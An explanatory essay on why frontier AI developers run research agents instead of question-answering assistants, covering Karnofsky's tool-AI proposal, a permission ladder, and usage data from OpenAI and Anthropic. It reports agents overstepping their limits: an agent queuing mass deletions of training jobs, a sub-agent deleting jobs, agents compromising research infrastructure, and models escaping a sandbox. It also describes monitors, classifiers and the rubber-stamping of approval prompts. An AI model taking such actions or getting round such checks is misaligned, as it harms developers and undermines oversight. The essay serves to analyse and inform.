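# Why frontier AI developers use research agents internally instead of question-answering assistants

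## Question-answering assistants, agents and the permissions between them

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, use their own models to help build the next ones. They increasingly do so with research agents, which are AI systems that pursue a research or coding task over many steps by running code and using other tools themselves. An older proposal in AI safety would have ruled this out by limiting a powerful AI system to answering questions and leaving every resulting action to people. The same model can serve in either role. The roles differ in the software around the model and the access that the company grants it, and several arrangements fall between the two extremes.

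A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. However long it is trained, that is all it can do by itself. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, and then usually trains it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the network is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may depend on the final answer to a mathematics problem, or on whether the finished code for a programming task passes its tests. An attempt at a programming task can run to hundreds of commands.

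An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a file reader, a command line or a web search. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next request. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it. An agent can also start sub-agents, which run the same kind of loop on parts of the task.

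An agent's permissions are what it is technically able to read, change, run or send without asking a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the surrounding software enforces the permission rules, not the model. Anthropic explains that a written instruction affects what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) sorts the permissions an AI system might hold inside its developer into three loose groups. Access permissions cover reading the company's code or using its computing power, write permissions cover producing things such as the training code for a successor model, and execute permissions cover putting that code into the company's repository without waiting for an engineer.

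Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was deployed this way for six months before its release. This definition is too narrow for some purposes, because a developer can sell a model to the public and also run it internally with wider permissions. A broader definition covers any use of a model inside the company that built it.

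### The oracle and the tool

Proposals to restrict AI to answering questions are older than today's assistants and were meant for machines far more intelligent than any person. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the worry that such a machine would have great power to direct the future according to goals that its builders had got wrong. Because getting the goals right had proved harder than expected, the paper examines a way to limit what a machine with bad goals could do, which is to build it as an oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

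An oracle-restricted assistant is an AI system that may only answer questions, while people carry out every action that follows. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) warned in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating the people who read their output. Removing an oracle's other means of acting does not address this danger. Many writers also assume that an oracle sits in a "box", cut off from other systems, and Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, notes that some treat the two ideas as one. For a company choosing how to use an assistant, the division of labour between the AI and people matters more than whether the AI is cut off from other systems.

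Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different proposal in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He proposed software modelled on Google Maps, which scores many possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore the advice. He described such software as first calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then summarising the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action.

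Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was a confined agent with its own goal and possibly a reason to deceive the people confining it. A tool would have no goal, so it could not meaningfully be said to "want" anything, and nobody would have reason to expect its reports to be deceptive. He thought a very capable AI run as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI run as an agent.

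He hoped to prevent a powerful system from carrying out a badly specified plan before anyone had looked at it. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that launching an all-powerful agent based on a theory allows for none. A forum post, *Tools versus agents*, gives a crude example. An AI that has to prevent human suffering finds that it could either kill everyone or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. An agent executes whichever plan scores higher, while a tool lists both so that a person can reject the first.

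Both proposals leave much the same work to people. They have to decide what to ask, supply the facts, judge whether the answer is right and what it omits, act on it, observe the result and ask the next question. This is no burden for a driver with a map, but a research problem may need two hundred rounds of trial and correction, and a person has to do this work in every round.

### The ladder of permissions

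A company can choose from several levels of independence between an assistant that only answers questions and a fully independent agent. The table ranks these levels, and at each one the assistant takes over some work that a person did at the next lower level.

| Rung | What the assistant can do | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | Answer from its training and from whatever the person pastes in | Collect the evidence, judge the answer, carry out every step, report back |
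| 2. Read-only search | Look through code, logs, documents or the web, then answer | Run every test and make every change |
| 3. Code run in a sealed container | Write and run programs on copies of files, with no route to the network or to live systems | Choose what goes into the container, carry results out and apply them |
| 4. Changes that a person approves one by one | Edit real files and run real commands, pausing for consent before each | Read each request and accept or refuse it |
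| 5. The employee's own credentials | Do whatever the employee's login allows, without pausing at each step | Set the task, review the outcome and answer for it |
| 6. Unattended work with sub-agents and cluster access | Work for hours, divide the task among sub-agents, start and stop jobs on the computing cluster | Fix the goal, budget and limits beforehand, respond to alarms, read the report |

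Suppose a training run on several hundred GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic of training) crashes every night after about eleven hours, and an engineer wants to know why. With a question-answering assistant, she pastes the error message and part of the log into a chat window. The assistant lists common causes: exhausted memory, a damaged data file, a faulty machine, a network timeout. She checks each in turn and reports what she finds. If the line that explains the crash is in a log she didn't think to paste, the assistant never sees it.

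With read-only search, the assistant can read all the logs. It finds that every crash happens at the same part of the training data and that a colleague rewrote the data-loading code the week before. It suggests that one very long document overflows a buffer. This answer is much better, but it is still a guess that the engineer has to test.

The assistant tests the guess itself in a sealed container. It trains a tiny model on the suspect data, reproduces the crash, writes a fix and reruns the test without a crash. The engineer now has a fix with some evidence behind it, but she must still judge whether the tiny run resembles the real one, since some faults appear only when hundreds of machines work together. She must then install the fix and restart the job.

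On the fourth rung, the assistant works on the real repository and asks permission before each edit or command. Claude Code's Manual mode is close to this. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The engineer no longer types the edits and commands herself, but she has to stay at her desk to approve them.

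The assistant can use her credentials to install the correction, restart the run and message the colleague who wrote the faulty code, all in her name. Its access now depends on her job rather than on the task, so a login that opens the data-loading code may also open other teams' experiments or the files that hold a finished model. Security engineers try to prevent this by following the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access that its work requires. The companion report on agents to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege first and traceable identity second among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Using the engineer's credentials makes both principles hard to follow, because the agent may have more access than it needs and a log that records only her name does not show whether she or the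 agent gave a command.

At the highest level of permission, the agent works overnight after the engineer goes home. It watches the run, sends out sub-agents to test four explanations for a problem at once on different parts of the cluster, applies the correction that works, restarts training from the last saved state and leaves a report for the morning. A mistake at this level can be expensive, whereas the same mistake by a question-answering assistant would only be a bad suggestion in a chat window. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the company's own agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs. A second model, which reviews the agent's commands before they run, flagged them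 in time.

The ladder is a simplification because it combines two controls that engineers can set separately, whether the agent has to ask before it acts and what its actions can reach. In Anthropic's documentation, permission modes govern the first, while sandboxes and other forms of isolation govern the second. An agent that never asks but works in a sealed container with no credentials may be able to do less damage than one that asks every time but has an administrator's login. Companies can also remove single permissions from a rung. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, so an agent on the top rung could in principle restart jobs but be unable to open a particular directory. Sub-agents need the same attention because, Anthropic warns, they run without prompts by default if their parent agent does.

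### Where question answering ends

On a strict reading of the 2012 definition, only the first rung is oracle-restricted. The second belongs with it for most purposes because people still make every change, and Karnofsky explicitly allowed his tool a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions" for collecting data, such as queries to Google. The third rung is borderline. From the fourth rung up, the assistant acts on real systems, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's test even if a person approves each action.

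People dispute nearly every part of this boundary. A web search resembles reading, but it sends the query outside the company, and a query that quotes confidential code discloses that code. This is one reason to count sending among the permissions. People also disagree about the sealed container. Running a program there to check an answer resembles calculation, which Karnofsky's tool does by definition, and it changes nothing outside the container. But the assistant is choosing actions, observing results and choosing again, as an agent does, and it stays confined only if the container has no security flaws. Someone who fears bad changes to live systems can reasonably put the third rung with the oracles, but someone who fears that a capable system will look for a way out has less reason to.

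Even on the first rung, where the model only answers questions, it acts through the engineer if she pastes every suggested command into her terminal unread. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky, the essayist Gwern observes that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of Karnofsky's original argument, illustrated the difficulty with a joke in which a tool works out how to achieve peace on earth, reports its plan and waits for someone to press Enter, and two years later there are only crickets.

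Measurements support this objection at the fourth rung. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so the figure proves little by itself. A stronger test came from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because their own code wasn't at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the human reviewer with a model, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even after generous allowance for both points, approval of a command is weak evidence that a person has judged it.

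Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual requests. Many of those refusals must be about taste or design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read a plan before answering and scrutinise it more than a single request. A plan is also close to what Karnofsky wanted his tool to display. An agent that submits one plan and then carries it out without asking again is higher on the ladder than one that asks for permission fifty times, but it may preserve more of the judgement he hoped to keep with people.

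The boundary also shifts as people use a tool. Karnofsky expected people to let a tool skip particular steps of human review for data collection once those steps had proved reliable. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, the post containing Karnofsky's proposal, described the same habit in ordinary office automation, where people write something that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Claude Code's users do much the same with their settings. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts.

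## What research agents do inside frontier developers

AI use inside Anthropic has moved from chatbots to agents in roughly three stages. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), employees asked early chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025 and copied the output into their text editors. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. OpenAI describes a similar change among its researchers. Both companies published measurements of this change during 2026, but they measured different things. Their figures can't be applied to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, whose staff, code and internal tools are different.

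### How much the agents run

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 a day of inference, the computation needed to run a trained model. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures come from OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which values the computation at API prices, the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. Researchers here include everyone in the research organisation, even managers and people who build infrastructure, and the data miss some usage because staff keep changing their tools.

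Spending measured this way can rise because agents do more work or because staff move to a more expensive model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the median on OpenAI's chart as close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, with a steep climb starting in late July. He guessed that employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the climb may reflect the new model's price.

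OpenAI also measured how long its agents ran, which does not depend on price. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is one agent running for eight hours. Before June the ratio was below one. The ratio does not measure output, because an agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much to it as one that spends six hours solving the problem, and an agent that finishes a day's human work in ten minutes adds almost nothing.

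TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* put the median researcher's use at $1,500 a day in September and the 90th percentile's at $11,000. The November follow-up to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, put the October figures at $2,400 and $23,000. At the October rate, 250 days of the median researcher's use would cost an outside customer $600,000. The 90th percentile is almost ten times the median, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the total.

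Running time also rose, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the 3.1 in September, because calendar days include weekends. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per human workday. Nobody can supervise eight agents by watching each one. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In September, OpenAI's count of simultaneous agents included sub-agents, so one instruction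 could have put several agents to work.

### Which parts of research the agents do

To find out what all this running time went into, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the kind of work it served. It used a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which divides AI research and development into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
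2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the serving of models going.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

The agents' work was measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes. In January 2026, most of their tokens went into research and infrastructure code, which belongs to the building phase. By August, every category had grown, and OpenAI singled out technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of output.

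As agents have provided more technical help, OpenAI researchers have asked their colleagues for less. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where posts had risen to make up for the decline. Much of this help consists of answering questions, which an oracle-restricted assistant could do, but researchers now take their questions to an agent that can also work on the faulty system.

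Token counts probably understate agents' role in planning, because a decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines. Interviews, which don't rely on token counts, also suggest that people still make most of the decisions. OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pre-training (the first, text-prediction stage) credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named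 for both models. Infobae also quotes a researcher who has no confidence that people will keep this advantage for long.

### How often a person has to step in

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks in researchers' sessions with agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. This count does not distinguish a one-line hint from a complete change of plan.

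The November report estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Such changes could bias the rate upward if researchers learned to choose tasks that suit agents, or downward if they came to trust agents with harder ones.

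The rates behind these averages differ widely by kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI with others that TechRadar and iXBT took from the same report. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are narrower tasks.

| Work | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
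| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Agents did best at watching, answering and explaining, most of which an assistant with read-only access could also do. They did much worse at building or starting things. This pattern could support restricting AI to answering questions, since that would remove the permissions agents use least reliably. But researchers still gave agents a great deal of coding work. An agent may complete most of a task before a person has to correct it, and the table counts that session as a failure. The table can also count flawed work as a success. Researchers told OpenAI that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix.

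### Agents and chatbots under one roof

OpenAI's employees can use either Codex or ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, so their choices give some indication of which they find more useful. In June 2026, OpenAI and researchers from Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania published a study of Codex use. Codex accounted for 99.8% of employees' weekly output tokens, according to OpenAI's summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

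The same summary gives a lower figure for the average worker, just over 85%. Both figures can be true because the higher one gives more weight to people who generate more tokens. Suppose one employee generates a million tokens, 99.9% of them with Codex, and another generates ten thousand, 70% of them with Codex. The average of their two shares is about 85%, but Codex produced 99.6% of their combined tokens because the first employee generated nearly all of them. The average is a better measure of what staff prefer, since it counts a recruiter as much as an engineer who runs agents all night.

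The change over time is better evidence. Through August 2025, the average OpenAI worker used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens, and ChatGPT remained the default for months after Codex's public release. By December 2025, the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex. Legal, finance and recruiting followed around April 2026 and switched faster than the engineers had. ChatGPT was available the whole time, so workers did not switch for lack of an alternative, and an interest in programming does not explain why the lawyers switched.

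OpenAI is an unusual employer, however, because it builds and sells Codex and has every reason to want its staff to use it. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, the study treats the company as a case where the usual obstacles of cost, access, training and buy-in have mostly gone. Codex produced 63% of output tokens at outside organisations and 16.5% among individual users. Among people on consumer plans who had used either product in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. Some of the difference must come from price and habit, and some from the kind of work people do. The OpenAI figures therefore show what employees choose when an agent costs them nothing and their employer wants them to use it, as is also the case for researchers at frontier developers.

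Token counts exaggerate the change because an agent writes far more per request than a chatbot, including commands, drafts, notes on its progress and new attempts after failures. If an employee asks ChatGPT twenty questions and gets 500-token answers, then gives Codex one task on which it generates a million tokens, Codex accounts for 99% of the tokens but only one of the 21 requests. Codex's count also includes any plain questions that people type into it out of convenience. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how often people wanted an answer and how often they wanted something done.

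### Code and a crashed cluster at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its code written by its AI model, Claude. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the shared codebase that the company's products and research run on. The share was in the low single digits before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. The company considers its 80% figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining code includes some that other software generated automatically.

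Claude's share of the lines of code is a poor measure of who made the decisions. An engineer may set the goal, reject two designs and review the third without writing a line. Anthropic warns that line counts measure quantity rather than quality, whether they are used to compare authors or to track output per engineer. Claude also does some of the reviewing, as an automated reviewer that checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic calculated retrospectively that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has still become a bottleneck, because agents write code faster than people can read it.

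In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer assigned the live incident to Claude, giving it "little more than some text content and cluster access". Claude went through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated the cause, an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

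Anthropic chose this example, and a company is unlikely to illustrate such an article with one of its agents' failures. More broadly, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended class of tasks, which includes the crash, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. This rate isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how loosely the user specified them and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. Both figures also rely on an AI judge that may miss errors the user also missed.

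In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs and how closely people direct it. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and it collaborated or led in more than 90%. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which the AI would find the problem, solve it and deploy the solution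 without a person. Claude wrote 80% of merged lines of code in May but led only 26% of the work in August, which suggests that people still directed much of the work on code they no longer wrote.

Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

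### What the agents can reach

Companies have published less about their internal agents' permissions than about how much the agents work. OpenAI's September report doesn't list what a researcher's Codex session can read, change or send, so readers have to infer it from the tasks. An agent that monitors a training run must be able to read its logs or measurements, and one that launches a run must be able to start jobs on a cluster, directly or through some other system. This access, together with the sub-agents, puts at least part of OpenAI's use on the top rung of the ladder. The task list doesn't show whether the same agents can open the files that hold a finished model.

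OpenAI has disclosed more about the environments in which its models train and run experiments. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, and later restored it with significant extra restrictions. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted the model to research environments with higher security. Permissions at OpenAI therefore depend partly on which model is doing the work. Agents can also gain access beyond what they were permitted. In another case OpenAI disclosed that summer, models under evaluation escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

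Anthropic described its own restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so an agent working there cannot send data to the internet unless someone has opened a route. The most autonomous internal agents work either in sandboxes or under a classifier that checks their commands, and an automated system reviews changes to infrastructure code before they merge. Anthropic has also reduced the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems that contain customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An automated account may not belong to an AI agent, but the wording implies that some software had this access without a person's approval each time. The reduction does not show how much software still has it.

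Anthropic also monitors what agents do, as well as limiting what they can reach. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, where a monitor checked every action before it ran. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. The low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor misses some of what they attempt. A second system checks transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about fifty of the most serious reach a person.

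Agents outside that platform have had much looser supervision. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor covered with its automated monitoring, according to a commentary by ai.rud.is (2026). The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with the setting that skips permission prompts, and one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of these agents when they noticed that the jobs had disappeared. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

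## Why running experiments beats answering questions about them

The main technical reason to give an agent access to a cluster is that it can then test its own suggestions. Empirical machine learning research repeats five steps: propose a change, write the code, run it, read the result and revise the proposal. A model limited to answering questions can do every step except run the code, so in each round a person has to run it and bring back the result.

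A question-answering assistant sees only what a person pastes in, usually the final score, which may not be enough to judge a method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give an example in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study of research agents at Anthropic. A promising method can score badly because its gradients, the signals that adjust the network during training, grow out of control. Anyone who sees only the score will probably drop the method, while an agent that reads the training log can correct a setting and run it again.

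### What a human relay costs

In a hypothetical example, a fix needs 20 attempts, and each takes 5 minutes of machine time. If a person relays messages between the assistant and the machine, each attempt also takes 5 minutes of her time for copying, launching and reporting, plus a 20-minute wait while she does other work.

| Minutes | Agent runs the loop | Person relays |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time per attempt | 5 | 5 |
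| Handling per attempt | 0 | 5 |
| Waiting per attempt | 0 | 20 |
| Total for 20 attempts | 100 | 600 |

The agent finishes in 100 minutes, and the relay takes 600. Waiting accounts for 400 of the 500 extra minutes. The person could avoid it by staying at her screen, which would cut the total to 200 minutes, but she would get little else done.

The example assumes that the model writes its answers instantly and that both routes need the same number of attempts. Its result also depends heavily on the experiments being short. If each attempt took eight hours to train, the agent would need 160 hours and the relay a little over 168, a difference of about 5%. In practice the gap would be somewhat larger, because the person relaying results wouldn't see a run that ended at midnight until morning.

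Handling time is harder to avoid when many agents work at once. If every 5 minutes of machine time requires 5 minutes of handling, an agent running all day needs one person working all day. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August, so at that ratio of handling to machine time it would need 3.1 people relaying messages for every person now at work. If each hour of machine time required 5 minutes of handling, the same workload would need about one person relaying messages for every four now at work.

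The person could also save trips by asking for 20 suggestions at once and running them all in parallel, but then the twentieth suggestion couldn't draw on the result of the first. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) make the same point about computing power: a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, but a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round.

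*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost when a model proposes all its ideas before seeing any results. GPT-5 suggested ways to improve a program that trains a small language model, and an automated system coded and ran each idea. In one condition, GPT-5 proposed up to 240 ideas without seeing any results. In the other, it proposed them in batches of 80 and saw the results of earlier batches before writing the next. From the second batch onward, the best idea found with feedback was clearly better than the best found without it. This was one model on one task, but both conditions had the same number of ideas, so the difference came from seeing results.

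### Amdahl's law

A slow relay also limits how much a company gains from a better model. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/s)

Suppose 60% of a project's time goes to work that AI makes six times faster. That work now takes 10% of the original time and the rest still takes 40%, so the project takes half as long. Even if the accelerated work took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

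In the relay example, machine time is 100 of the 600 minutes. Infinitely fast hardware would save those 100 minutes and make the work 1.2 times faster. Removing the relay would make it six times faster on the same hardware.

Gwern applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. The incentive to remove the overseer therefore grows as the program improves, and Gwern expects firms to accept a replacement that is worse than the person in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

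When agents run experiments themselves, people no longer have to relay suggestions and results, but some other step becomes the slowest, as code review did at Anthropic. A training run that needs a week of computation still takes a week when an agent starts it.

### Gwern's case that agents learn more

Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what they learn from. Some data and experiments are more informative than others, and some parts of a problem deserve more computation. A system that makes these choices itself should learn more from the same resources than one that has to work with whatever it receives.

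Statistics offers well-understood examples. In a trial with a fixed sample size, researchers collect every observation even if the early ones have already answered the question. In a sequential trial, they check the results as they go and can often stop after a fraction of the sample. Adaptive designs can also take more measurements of the quantities that are hardest to estimate, and Gwern cites gains of 50% or more over spreading the measurements evenly.

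The essay includes a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so it can match the tool when other actions don't help and do better when they do. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must work long enough for its exploration to pay off.

The proof is sound, but it compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. A real agent may spend a night of cluster time on a poor idea or delete a colleague's jobs, and the proof doesn't account for such mistakes. It also gives no estimate of how large the agent's advantage is.

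Question-answering assistants can also make many of the choices on Gwern's list. For example, every current language model uses attention to focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and current assistants can vary how long they reason before answering. But limiting a model to answering questions removes its direct control over experiments. A person who faithfully ran every experiment the model specified would restore that control, but more slowly.

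Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark offers a test of this by splitting the work between two models. A "Researcher" describes experiments and interprets the results, and a "Coder" writes the code, runs it on a GPU and reports back. The Researcher can follow the measurements but can't run experiments or see the code. The score compares how much computation the model and the best human expert need to reach the same result, so a model that needs twice as much as the expert scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as the Researcher, with another copy of itself as the Coder, and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

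The two scores are statistically indistinguishable, although the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a moderate difference in either direction. Separating the model that designs experiments from the one that runs them apparently did little harm to performance, as long as the model running them was quick, skilled and always available. This weakens the claim that a model has to act to do good research. But it doesn't support using an oracle-restricted assistant, because the Coder is an agent with access to a GPU. The split also cost more, at $190 a run compared with $101 for the single agent.

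### Predicting the result instead

A restricted assistant would need far fewer experiments if it could predict their results, but the plausibility of a proposal is a poor guide to how it will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored each idea before and after the work. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. Models have since improved, but a person reading an assistant's proposal still has to judge it without results, as the reviewers did before the work began.

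Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested newer models on 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. They showed each model the existing code, its score and the change, and asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of five models, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. It was worse at predicting how much the score would change. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.49) and consistently underestimated large effects.

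Predictions this good are useful for deciding what to run. Under a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. But accuracy varied greatly by task, from an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and a person wouldn't know beforehand how accurate the predictions would be for her task. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions "cannot yet replace running the experiments".

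A model's predictions improve when it can read about past experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings. In the five where they tested it, giving a model records from the same setting raised the average correlation between its predicted ranking and the actual one from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, adding records at low reasoning effort raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.89, while increasing the effort to maximum without records raised it only to 0.65.

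This is the most favorable recent finding for question answering. A company could get much better advice from a restricted assistant by giving it an archive of the company's past experiments, and Wang and colleagues found that records from other settings also helped, though less. But a person or an agent still has to run the experiments that go into the archive. The experiments for Wang and colleagues' archive took 171,862 GPU-hours, and research in a new direction begins with few relevant records.

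### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its user has. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. Even a plan that doesn't explicitly include this step could turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

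A modest version of this argument applies to today's models. Anyone asked for the quickest way to make 20 attempts at a fix should recommend letting software run them, which saves 500 minutes in the example above. An assistant could give this advice without having any goal of its own. The advice is also easy to follow, because the same model can run as an agent.

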